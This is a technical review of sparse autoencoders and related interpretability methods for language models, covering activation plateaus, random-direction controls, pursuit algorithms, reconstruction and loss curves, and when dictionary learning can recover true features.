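Later studies have also found plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how the output changed when moving between pairs of real activations in OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In untrained networks the output changed almost linearly. In trained ones it stayed nearly constant and then jumped, and the jump was sharper with more training and in larger models. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large the plateaus become flatter with each layer between the perturbation and the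 measurement. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same to attention had little effect. A learned direction and its controls therefore have to be added at the same layer, and an early layer gives the clearest contrast.

The result about directions has not held up as well. Both kinds of target direction partly erase the starting activation, and Daniel found that this inflates the effect. Giglemiani and colleagues cite similar work by Lindsey, in which deleting an active latent harmed the model much more than doubling it, although both move the activation equally far. When the directions left out the starting activation, the difference between real and Gaussian targets almost disappeared. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the second experiment.

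### The dispute over SAE errors

An SAE's reconstruction differs from the original activation by some distance ε. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024), Gurnee tested whether this error changes the model's output more than a random error of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and separately with points chosen uniformly at distance ε from the original, over 2 million tokens. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

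Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the extra divergence. The first was that SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect. The second was that SAE errors might add up across a text, since they are correlated between tokens and random errors are not. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as a random error did. The excess varied widely. Compared with 500 random points per token, many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random point, and many others were far worse.

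The post acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that activations do not vary equally in all directions and the network may ignore some dimensions. Suppose the later layers respond equally to k of the d dimensions and ignore the rest, and the SAE error lies entirely within those k. On average, only k/d of a random perturbation's squared length falls there, so for small perturbations the SAE error's divergence is d/k times the random one's. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so an ordinary error within those k dimensions would produce the whole gap, with ratios of 2.2 to 4.5, if k were between about 350 and 170.

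A commenter suggested that the gap might be evidence in the SAEs' favour. The commenter argued that random noise is nearly perpendicular to every feature, so the network suppresses it, whereas an SAE with the right directions makes errors along features. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then always stand out from random ones, but they did not always do so. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The errors are therefore systematic, so isotropic noise models them poorly.

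Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with better controls. This is the paper version of the work in which Daniel recommended differences between unrelated activations. They used the same model and again about 2 million tokens, and replaced each activation with a point at distance ε along one of three directions:

- an isotropic random direction, as in Gurnee's experiment
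- the difference between two Gaussian samples with the mean and covariance of real activations
- the difference between two real activations, neither of them the one under test

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with the first control, but it mostly closed with the other two. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with different L0 values caused nearly the same divergence as the covariance-matched differences. At other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes more harmful than these controls and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain the variation.

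They also varied the perturbation length at layer 6 from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are 81.59 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the curve for the error direction stayed close to the covariance-matched one throughout. For SAEs trained end to end, meaning that their loss rewards preserving the network's output, the error direction had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly.

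SAE errors were first judged unusually harmful and are now judged about as harmful as other errors that follow the covariance of the activations. Reconstructions still distort the output more than isotropic noise of the same length. That matters to anyone who runs a network with an SAE inserted, but it is no longer evidence of a problem specific to SAEs.

### Learned directions against the stricter control

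The same controls also weaken some evidence in favour of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the given text. Every SAE's directions changed the output more than isotropic ones, but only some SAEs' directions changed it more than covariance-matched differences, while others changed it less. Directions from SAEs with lower L0 had larger effects, possibly because they lie closer to the leading principal components. At an L0 of about 30, directions from end-to-end SAEs had no more influence than those from ordinary SAEs, although end-to-end SAEs might seem likely to find the most influential directions.

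*Finding features in transformers* (2026) compared SAE directions with contrastive ones. Each contrastive direction was the difference between two mean activations over 30 matched prompts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin translations. In Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than differences between random activations did. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random differences. In Qwen, steering by about 20 degrees made some 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the response peaked at roughly the same angle.

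The design favours the contrastive directions because moving an English activation towards Mandarin subtracts the English mean, which partly erases the starting activation. The random differences involve unrelated texts, so some of the gap may come from this erasure.

### Stable concepts that the network may not use

The option-pricing study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, compares three kinds of evidence on the same latents. Its data cover 45 trading sessions of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Five concept families recurred across training runs: moneyness, the fund's price, interest rates, lagged skew, and lagged curvature. Skew and curvature measure how volatility varies with strike price.

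Linear probes, which predict a quantity from the values of the latents, explained 27% to 49% of the variance on held-out data in four quantities unrelated to moneyness, including lagged skew, lagged curvature and the fund's price. By the usual standards of stability and readability, most of the five families would count as features of the network.

The third kind of evidence came from patching, which replaces a latent's value and measures the change in the forecast. Only moneyness had a larger effect than randomly chosen latents (p < 0.001). The study also patched pairs of latents and compared them with 300 random pairs. About 8 of the random pairs had an interaction at least as large as the one between moneyness and lagged skew (p = 0.030). This evidence is modest because five families form ten pairs, and correcting for only two tests would raise the p-value to 0.06.

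The failures may mean that the network carries information about, say, the fund's price without using it in the forecast, or that several latents share the information, so patching one changes little. The result for pairs suggests that lagged skew may matter in combination with moneyness, even though it showed no effect alone.

Fujisawa and Kondo report a similar split in a language model in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They trained crosscoders (dictionaries fitted jointly to two networks) on Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Some features specific to one version recurred across training runs. In 100 paired trials, however, the effect of ablating these features was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of a random control of matched magnitude. A sample of that size could miss a difference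 of several percentage points.

### Large perturbations and selected directions

Beyond the plateau, every direction changes the output. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiment, perturbations towards Gaussian samples caused the same kind of jump as those towards real activations, but at a length about 5 units greater. Testing only at length 40 would have shown large effects for both and perhaps no difference, so it is better to compare the whole curves of output change against length.

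Random perturbations can even produce improvements that appear specific. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) swapped activation directions between a model's failed and successful runs on the same 44 multiple-choice questions. Giving a failed run the direction from a successful one corrected 75% of the answers, but matched random directions corrected about 39%. The reverse swap caused failure in 34% of successful runs, compared with about 1% for random directions. The reverse swap had the more specific effect despite its lower raw rate, which is clear only from the comparison with random directions.

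Random directions are also the wrong comparison for a direction that someone chose for its effect on the output. Suppose the later layers multiply a 768-dimensional activation by a random square matrix, so that no direction has a special role. If we measure the effect as the squared change in the result, the most sensitive direction has about 4 times the average effect, according to random-matrix theory. The effects of random directions have a standard deviation of only about 5% of the average, so the most sensitive direction is nearly 60 standard deviations above the average. Testing on new inputs would not reveal the problem, because the direction is more sensitive on every input. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much sensitivity to expect without learned features.

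### One direction or a mixture of several

A direction can have a large, interpretable effect and still combine two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, steered Gemma-2-9B along a direction for poverty, another for femininity and a combination of the two. Steered along the combination, the model continued the opening words "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman. A researcher who had found only the combined direction could have mistaken it for a single feature.

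They therefore compare directions with their own mixtures. For two perpendicular directions, they measure how far an activation has to move along each before the response passes a threshold, and use these distances as units. They then fit an exponent p so that a mixed perturbation with components x and y reaches the threshold when

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

In an equal mixture, both components are 2^(−1/p), so the total length is √2·2^(−1/p). When p is 2, this length is exactly 1, and the mixture is as effective as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a longer perturbation, as expected if the network responds to the two directions separately and suppresses combinations. Each component is measured relative to the perturbation length needed along its direction alone, so unusual sensitivity to one direction does not by itself raise p.

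The median p was 2.30 over 318 pairs of contrastive directions, 2.19 for the most active SAE latents, 2.02 for both isotropic directions and averaged differences between random activations, and 1.97 for principal components. For contrastive directions, p stayed above 2 in all six models tested. It fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions.

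The effect in language models is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a perturbation only about 5% longer than a single direction does. The result for SAE latents is also compatible with the earlier finding that SAE directions break the plateau no sooner than random ones, since p does not measure how soon a direction breaks it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for the directions with the highest p. In these preliminary experiments, the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features, so they treat p above 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

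## Reconstruction error as directions are added

Researchers can also test a whole set of directions at once by rebuilding each activation from k of them and plotting the remaining error against k. The error falls for random directions too, so the evidence is how much faster it falls for the learned ones.

### Fixed directions and a fresh choice for each input

Let E(k) be the smallest reconstruction error achievable with k directions, as a fraction of the activations' variance, so that the explained variance is 1 − E(k). This definition covers two different curves. In principal component analysis, the same k directions serve every input. If h is an activation minus the mean, and P_S h is the closest point to h that a set S of directions can build, then

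E_fixed(k) = min over S of ( mean of ‖h − P_S h‖² ) / ( mean of ‖h‖² )

The k leading principal components give the lowest reconstruction error possible with k directions, and that error equals the share of variance in the components left out. If three components have variances of 90, 9 and 1, the error falls from 1 with no directions to 0.10 with one, 0.01 with two and 0 with all three.

A dictionary D allows a fresh choice of k directions for each input, which moves the minimum inside the average:

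E_D(k) = mean of ( min over S in D of ‖h − P_S h‖² ) / ( mean of ‖h‖² )

Directions chosen separately for each input can explain much more variance than the same number of fixed directions. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features of equal strength, and each input activates exactly one of them, with a random sign. One fixed direction explains at most 1% of the variance, but one direction chosen for each input explains all of it. The choice itself carries information, since specifying 25 directions out of 100,000 takes about 330 bits per activation. A dictionary with 25 active directions therefore has an advantage over 25 principal components, even though both describe an activation with 25 coefficients.

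### Pursuit algorithms

There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 directions from 100,000. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, as Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) note in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every dictionary. Researchers use greedy methods that add one direction at a time, and the curves they plot lie on or above the true E_D(k). Three common methods share this outline, where the columns of D are the directions and r is the residual, the part of h not yet explained:

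```
r ← h,  S ← empty set,  z ← 0
repeat until S holds k directions:
    g ← Dᵀr                 (projection of r onto every direction)
    j ← index of the largest |gⱼ|
    add j to S
    update the coefficients z of the directions in S
    r ← h − Dz
```

The methods differ only in how they update the coefficients. Matching pursuit changes just the new one:

zⱼ ← zⱼ + gⱼ

Each step lowers the squared error by exactly gⱼ², so the error never rises. However, if the new direction overlaps with earlier ones, their coefficients are no longer the best available. Pati (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, corrects this by refitting all of them at every step:

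z_S ← the coefficients that minimise ‖h − D_S z_S‖²

Here D_S contains only the chosen columns. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen direction, so the algorithm never picks the same one twice. The refit costs memory and time. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, replace it with one step downhill:

c ← D_S g_S,  a ← (r·c) / ‖c‖²,  z_S ← z_S + a·g_S

The vector g_S is the direction of steepest descent, which the algorithm has already computed to choose j, and a is the best step length along it. The residual isn't exactly perpendicular to the directions already chosen, so gradient pursuit can select one of them again. This means k has to count distinct directions rather than steps.

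For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 1), the projections are 3 and 2.6. Every method therefore starts with (1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 1). The second direction has a projection of 0.8 on this residual. Matching pursuit subtracts 0.8 times that direction and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), a squared error of 0.36. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits both coefficients, to 2.25 and 1.25, and reaches zero error. Gradient pursuit takes the same second step as matching pursuit and starts adjusting earlier coefficients only at the third step.

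SAE latents are never negative, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also allows only nonnegative coefficients when it decomposes activations by gradient pursuit. The nonnegative variant picks the largest gⱼ instead of the largest |gⱼ|, stops if none is positive, and keeps all coefficients at or above zero. For the activation (1, 2), it picks (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a residual of (−0.32, 0.24). The residual's projection onto (1, 0) is negative, so the method stops with a squared error of 0.16. With signed coefficients, the error would have reached zero, using −0.5 for (1, 0) and 2.5 for (0.6, 0.8).

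Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found that selecting by gⱼ and by |gⱼ| picked the same directions from the trained dictionaries tested. Random directions have no preferred sign, so allowing both signs by using |gⱼ| is like doubling their number. The learned and random sets therefore need the same selection rule, even if the choice of rule makes no difference to the learned set.

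An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one pass and usually does worse than a pursuit on the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this shortfall the amortisation gap. On synthetic data with a known dictionary, starting with the SAE's values and optimising them further for each input matched the true latents best. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the trained decoder and replaces the encoder with gradient pursuit, which runs well on the usual hardware because it needs only matrix multiplications. An SAE that uses its own encoder would be at a disadvantage when compared with a random set of directions that uses a pursuit.

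A single SAE gives only one reliable point on the curve, because its encoder is trained for one level of sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the encoder, and the error of the resulting SAE falls steadily as it uses more latents at inference.

### What random directions achieve

The cosine between a residual and an isotropic random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d and is close to Gaussian. The largest of n independent standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n), so the best of n random directions has a cosine of about √(2 ln n / d). Subtracting the projection onto it removes the square of this cosine, or 2 ln n / d, from the residual's squared length. If every step has a new random set to choose from, the remaining error is

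E_chance(k) ≈ (1 − 2 ln n / d)ᵏ

Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda derive this curve for data compression in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012). They prove that, for long vectors, the curve reaches the theoretical limit for compressing Gaussian noise, and that other well-behaved data with the same variance give the same error. An isotropic set has no preferred direction, so its curve does not depend on where the activations lie.

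With n = 100,000 random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, each step removes 2 ln n / d = 23.03/4,096, or 0.56%, of the remaining squared length. After 25 steps the error is 0.9944²⁵, about 0.87, so directions with no meaning have explained 13% of the variance.

This estimate is somewhat too high, because √(2 ln n) is accurate only for extremely large n. For n = 100,000 it gives 4.80, but the largest of that many standard Gaussian numbers averages about 4.39. Using 4.39, the share removed per step is 0.47%, and 25 steps explain 11%. Simulations by Venkataramanan and colleagues fell short of the limit in the same way. At one compression rate, the greedy algorithm left an error of 0.41, compared with a limit of 0.33.

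A single set of 100,000 directions does even worse. Removing the best match barely changes the residual's direction, so the next choice is roughly the runner-up from the same list. The 25 largest of 100,000 standard Gaussian numbers have an average square of about 14, compared with 19 for the largest alone. The 25 chosen directions together explain 8% to 9% of the variance. Given the number of possible subsets, even an exhaustive search could hardly exceed 13%. Running the algorithm on an actual random set is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

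According to the formula, the chance level grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions in the set (n) and is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions (d). In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 25 directions from a random set of 100,000 would explain roughly 40%.

### Excess variance and the crossing point

One way to compare the two curves is to compute the excess variance at k, which is the variance that k learned directions explain minus the variance that k random ones explain. Another is to find the crossing point, the k at which the next learned direction would reduce the error by less than the next random one would. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses both, and calls the crossing point the occupancy of its J-space.

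Reporting the excess at the crossing point means reporting its highest value, because the excess grows as long as the next learned direction explains more variance than the next random one. Suppose successive learned directions explain 30, 12, 5 and 1 percentage points of the variance, and each random direction explains 3. The excess is then 27 points with one direction, 36 with two, 38 with three and 36 with four, so it peaks at the crossing point, k = 3.

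Psychologists have used a similar rule since 1965, when John Horn introduced parallel analysis to decide how many principal components to keep. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of rows and variables as the real data, computes their principal components, and keeps a real component only if its variance exceeds the average variance of the random components of the same rank. Later versions use the 95th percentile instead of the average.

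Parallel analysis fits components to both the real data and random data, so both sets of components benefit equally from overfitting. Random directions are not fitted to any data, so a learned set can outperform them partly because it was fitted.

Both rules can stop too early when the first component is large. Suppose ten standardised variables have a total variance of 10, and the first component accounts for 6. The other nine components share the remaining 4, an average of 0.44 each, so a second component with variance 1.1 is well above average. But in random data with 100 rows, the second component has a variance of about 1.35, so parallel analysis rejects the real one.

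The crossing point has the same problem, because the random set has a larger residual left to explain. Suppose the learned directions have explained 60% of the variance and the same number of random ones 9%. The next random direction captures about 0.32% of the remaining 91%, or 0.29% of the total. If the next learned direction adds 0.25%, less than the random one, the rule stops. Yet the best of 100,000 random directions would capture only 0.47% of the 40% that the learned set has left, or 0.19% of the total. Comparing learned and random directions on the same residual at each step would be fairer. In early related work, Davis and colleagues define noise relative to a dictionary and separate a signal's coherent structures from it.

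The crossing point is not a count of concepts either. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on synthetic data containing spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes (*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*). Depending on how many directions it used, an SAE gave each point on a shape its own direction, described the whole shape with a few shared directions, or did something in between. In real language models, they observed the intermediate case, in which one curved structure, such as temperature, is spread over several partly shared directions.

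### What distorts the comparison

A larger set is more likely to contain a good match. With d = 4,096, the best 25 directions from a random set of 1,000 explain about 3% of the variance, compared with 8% to 9% for a set of 100,000. A learned set of 100,000 would therefore explain over 5 percentage points more of the variance than the smaller random set, even if its directions were random.

The mean of the activations also affects the reconstruction curves. Suppose it accounts for three quarters of their average squared length. A learned direction along the mean removes most of the squared length in one step without distinguishing between inputs. The random set also looks better than it should if the researcher runs the pursuit on raw activations but divides the error by their variance. In this example the variance is a quarter of the average squared length, so each gain looks four times too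 large, and 8.5% of the squared length becomes 34% of the variance.

Subtracting the mean beforehand solves both problems but creates a smaller one for nonnegative decompositions. If a feature is active on most inputs, the mean includes its average contribution, so reconstructing an input without the feature takes a negative coefficient. SAEs avoid this by learning the constant c that they add to every reconstruction.

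Near-duplicate directions reduce the effective size of a set, so a randomly rotated copy of the learned set, which has the same overlaps, is a better control here than independently drawn directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures overlap with the Babel function, the largest total absolute cosine that any direction in the dictionary has with r others. SAEs with matching pursuit as their encoder learned dictionaries whose directions overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the directions they selected for any one input overlapped little. In standard SAEs, dictionaries with more overlap also had more overlap among the directions selected for an input.

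A few high-variance axes can change the result more than any of these. Suppose that activations with 4,096 entries vary equally along 100 dimensions and not at all along the rest. Isotropic directions still explain 8% to 9% with k = 25. Covariance-matched directions all lie within the 100 dimensions. The best of 100,000 captures about 18% of the squared length in one step, and 25 of them explain over 90%. A learned set that explained 80% would be far above the isotropic curve but below the covariance-matched one. Real activations are less extreme, but the chance curve depends more on their effective dimension than on the number of entries.

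Measuring reconstruction error on the data used to fit a dictionary favours learned directions over random ones. In the extreme case, a dictionary with as many directions as activations can store each activation as a direction and reach zero error at k = 1. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) computes explained variance on the data used to fit its dictionaries. That is reasonable for comparing dictionaries of similar size, but it would exaggerate their advantage over random directions. Mendoza-Smith trains on 200,000 tokens and measures the error on 5,000 others.

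Mendoza-Smith reports ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖ on the vertical axis, without squaring. A value of 0.3 on that scale is a squared error of 0.09, so readers can easily mistake good reconstruction for poor when comparing it with papers that report squared error.

### Why next-token loss gives a different curve

Reconstruction error weights every direction equally, even though the rest of the network depends on some directions more than others. In the example with variances of 90, 9 and 1, keeping the first two components leaves an error of just 0.01, even if the rest of the network uses only the third.

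Many papers therefore plot a second curve. They replace the activations with reconstructions from k directions, run the rest of the model and record its next-token loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. To make models comparable, they often convert it to a fraction:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_k) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_k is the loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them.

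The curves for explained variance and model loss can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predict each selected layer's activation from an earlier layer's with a linear map plus a constant, and train the SAE only on the prediction error. They compared these SAEs with ordinary ones on Pythia-1.4B, with k between 40 and 320. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every k (0.823 to 0.902, against 0.780 to 0.864 for the new ones). But when they replaced the activations of four layers at once with reconstructions computed from clean activations, the new SAEs gave a lower loss at every k. At k = 320, the loss with the new SAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

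The new SAEs' advantage was less consistent when earlier replacements had already altered the activations each layer received. Ordinary SAEs then did better at very low k, but the new SAEs overtook them at k = 160 and 320. The new SAEs also build each later layer's reconstruction partly from earlier layers, so the number of contributing directions can differ at the same k. Still, the dictionary that explained less variance preserved more of the information needed for the model's computation.

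Mendoza-Smith found a related gap between reconstruction accuracy and recovered loss in dictionaries whose directions have only a few nonzero entries. In Pythia-70M, these dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary ones but still recovered much of the loss. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions with seven nonzero entries recovered 84% as much loss as unrestricted ones, with 1/293 as many learned values in the decoder.

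Loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If L_zero were 12, Poduval and colleagues' result at k = 320 would count as 98.6% recovered. But the loss is still 0.138 higher than the clean model's, so the model gives the correct token about 13% less probability on average (as a geometric mean).

The error and loss curves also differ in shape. In matching pursuit, adding a direction cannot increase the reconstruction error, but it can increase the model's loss, since a partial reconstruction may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. Once the reconstruction is close enough to lie on the activation plateau, the loss can level off while the error keeps falling.

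At k = 25, a random set of directions may leave over 90% of the variance unexplained, so almost any learned set will give a lower loss simply because it reconstructs more. A more informative control, used in the dispute over SAE errors, adds a covariance-matched random error to the original activations, with the same length as the learned set's error. If the learned reconstruction gives a lower loss than this control, it has kept more of what the later layers use than its explained variance alone would suggest. The individual directions can still be wrong, because this comparison tests only the reconstruction as a whole.

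## When a sparse solution is unique, and when good reconstruction hides wrong directions

Good reconstruction would be strong evidence for the individual directions if only one dictionary could achieve it. Mathematicians have proved that this holds under certain conditions, but real activations may not meet them. Even on synthetic data with known features, SAEs often explain a fairly large share of the variance with mostly wrong directions.

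### Why only one dictionary may fit

Suppose every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most k out of m unknown directions. No method can recover the directions' order or scale, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficients changes nothing. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough varied samples determine everything else, as long as two different combinations of k directions never produce the same activation. Almost every set of directions in at least 2k dimensions meets this requirement, called the spark condition. Any method that then rebuilds all the samples exactly, with m directions and at most k at a time, must have found the original directions.

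The reason is geometric. If k is 1, each activation lies on the line of a single feature, so the dictionary has to contain those lines. If k is 2, the activations fill planes, each spanned by two features. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1.

The proof needs k + 1 samples of every possible combination of active features. That means 30 samples for five features active two at a time, but about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features active 40 at a time. Far fewer are enough if features are active independently and at random. In that case, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that on the order of n log n samples determine a dictionary of n directions in n dimensions. Their proof uses the fact that mixtures of features are active more often than single features. If each feature is active on 10%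 of samples, a mixture of two features' coefficients is nonzero on 19%, so the sparsest signals in the data are the features themselves. Their algorithm finds these efficiently with up to about √n features active per sample. However, the result doesn't cover superposition, where there are more features than dimensions.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, studied dictionaries with more directions than dimensions and allowed for noise. They showed that the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise. They also reduced the number of combinations of features that must be active together. For example, nine features could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with only the six triples formed by its rows and columns ever active together. Each feature can be identified because it is the only one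 shared by its row and column. If the fitted dictionary has ten directions instead of nine, the guarantee still covers eight of the original ones.

### Conditions that activations may break

Features that always occur together have no such intersection. Suppose that features 1 and 2, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), are always both active, and feature 1 is always more strongly active. The activation (3, 1) equals 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), but it also equals 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). Both descriptions use two directions and leave no error, so the data cannot be used to tell which pair is the true one.

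A similar ambiguity arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies a word starting with S. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss an identity that explains it. If the general feature has direction f₁ and strength z₁, and the specific one f₂ and z₂, then

z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ − z₂)f₁ + z₂(f₁ + f₂)

When the strengths are equal, the first term on the right vanishes and a single latent represents both features. This is how a latent for "short" absorbs part of the S-word latent's direction. If the specific feature is sometimes stronger, z₁ − z₂ would be negative on those inputs, which an SAE does not allow. The directions can still vary somewhat in that case, but this no longer affects which inputs activate each latent.

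Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but it probably has more features than an SAE has latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that holds when the number of features is unknown, but the unique solution is the smallest set of features that explains the data, which need not be the set the network uses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE fully recovers the features when it has enough latents and two features are almost never active at once. SAEs on language models have dozens or hundreds of active latents per token, so they are far from that sparse.

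The reconstruction also has to be nearly exact. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, restate the theory for SAEs, assuming that no two latents always occur together and that the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular. Two SAEs that meet these conditions and have low error on almost every input must have similar directions and activations, and the differences shrink to zero as the error does. But the paper's own SAEs on Pythia-160M left 15% to 18% of the squared length unexplained, and at that level of error the theorem may guarantee very little.

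The one-pass encoder causes part of the difficulty. Nelson and colleagues planted 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and an ordinary TopK SAE left 45% of the squared length unexplained. Allowing negative coefficients, which the data contained, reduced this to 32%. Adding a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions reduced it to 0.1%, and separately trained copies agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, the same changes reduced the error only from 17% to 15% and did not improve agreement between runs, so a better encoder is not enough for real activations.

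### Planted directions that SAEs fail to find

Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs recover known directions. They drew 3,200 directions uniformly at random in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with positive coefficients of similar size. Each direction was active independently of the others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the synthetic data. They counted a planted direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

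They compared TopK SAEs with three other types. BatchTopK limits active latents to an average of 20 per activation across a batch, instead of 20 for every activation. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested subsets of latents that must each reconstruct the activation without the rest.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3, whereas TopK found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features per input leaves fewer other solutions for training to settle on.

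An explained variance of 0.67 sounds reasonable, but it is close to chance here. Among 3,200 unrelated random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Because they all lean towards the activation, they also have an average cosine of about 0.08 with one another. Their sum, suitably scaled, explains

20·0.08 / (1 + 19·0.08) ≈ 0.63

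of the activation's squared length, and refitting the coefficients would raise this further. The three SAEs therefore did little better than directions that had nothing to do with the data.

This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which cover only solutions that are exact or nearly so. The planted directions with the right coefficients would reconstruct every activation exactly, so an SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained is far from the best solution.

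In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 1 in 16, with equal numbers of features in each tenfold range. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four types. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features but very little of the feature activity on a typical input. Whether that is a failure depends on the use, but it would matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour, and they could not detect the problem from explained variance.

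### When wrong directions reconstruct better

The SAEs in that experiment had the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that if L0 is too low, the true directions are no longer even the best solution.

An example with two features shows why. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally likely. An average of 1.33 features are active, but suppose the SAE can use only one latent per activation. With the true directions, it reconstructs the first two activations perfectly but recovers only one of the two features in the third. That leaves a squared error of 1 on the third activation, or 0.33 on average across all three.

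Now tilt the first direction to (0.83, 0.55) and leave the second alone:

- (1, 0) has a projection of 0.83 on the tilted direction, so the error is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.
- (0, 1) still uses the second direction, with no error.
- (1, 1) has a projection of 1.39 on the tilted direction, so the error is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08.

The average falls to 0.13, although the first latent now represents a mixture. If the SAE could use two latents at once, the true pair would rebuild all three activations exactly. The tilted pair could rebuild (1, 0) only with a negative coefficient.

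Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for perpendicular features and a simplified SAE that has no biases and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, a small tilt away from the true dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, so training moves the SAE away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

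They confirmed this with five features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two features active at a time. They started an SAE at the true solution with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on a component of that feature. This component was positive for positive correlations, negative for negative ones, and absent when there was no correlation. But the proof assumes only that features sometimes occur together, and it always favours a positive mixture. The trained SAEs had biases and separate encoders, which may account for the difference.

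A larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE holding the true features had 4.88. Comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as papers on SAEs routinely do, would therefore lead to rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too low damaged every latent. Some latents also mixed features when L0 was too high, but many stayed intact. An SAE that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when L0 later rose to the correct value.

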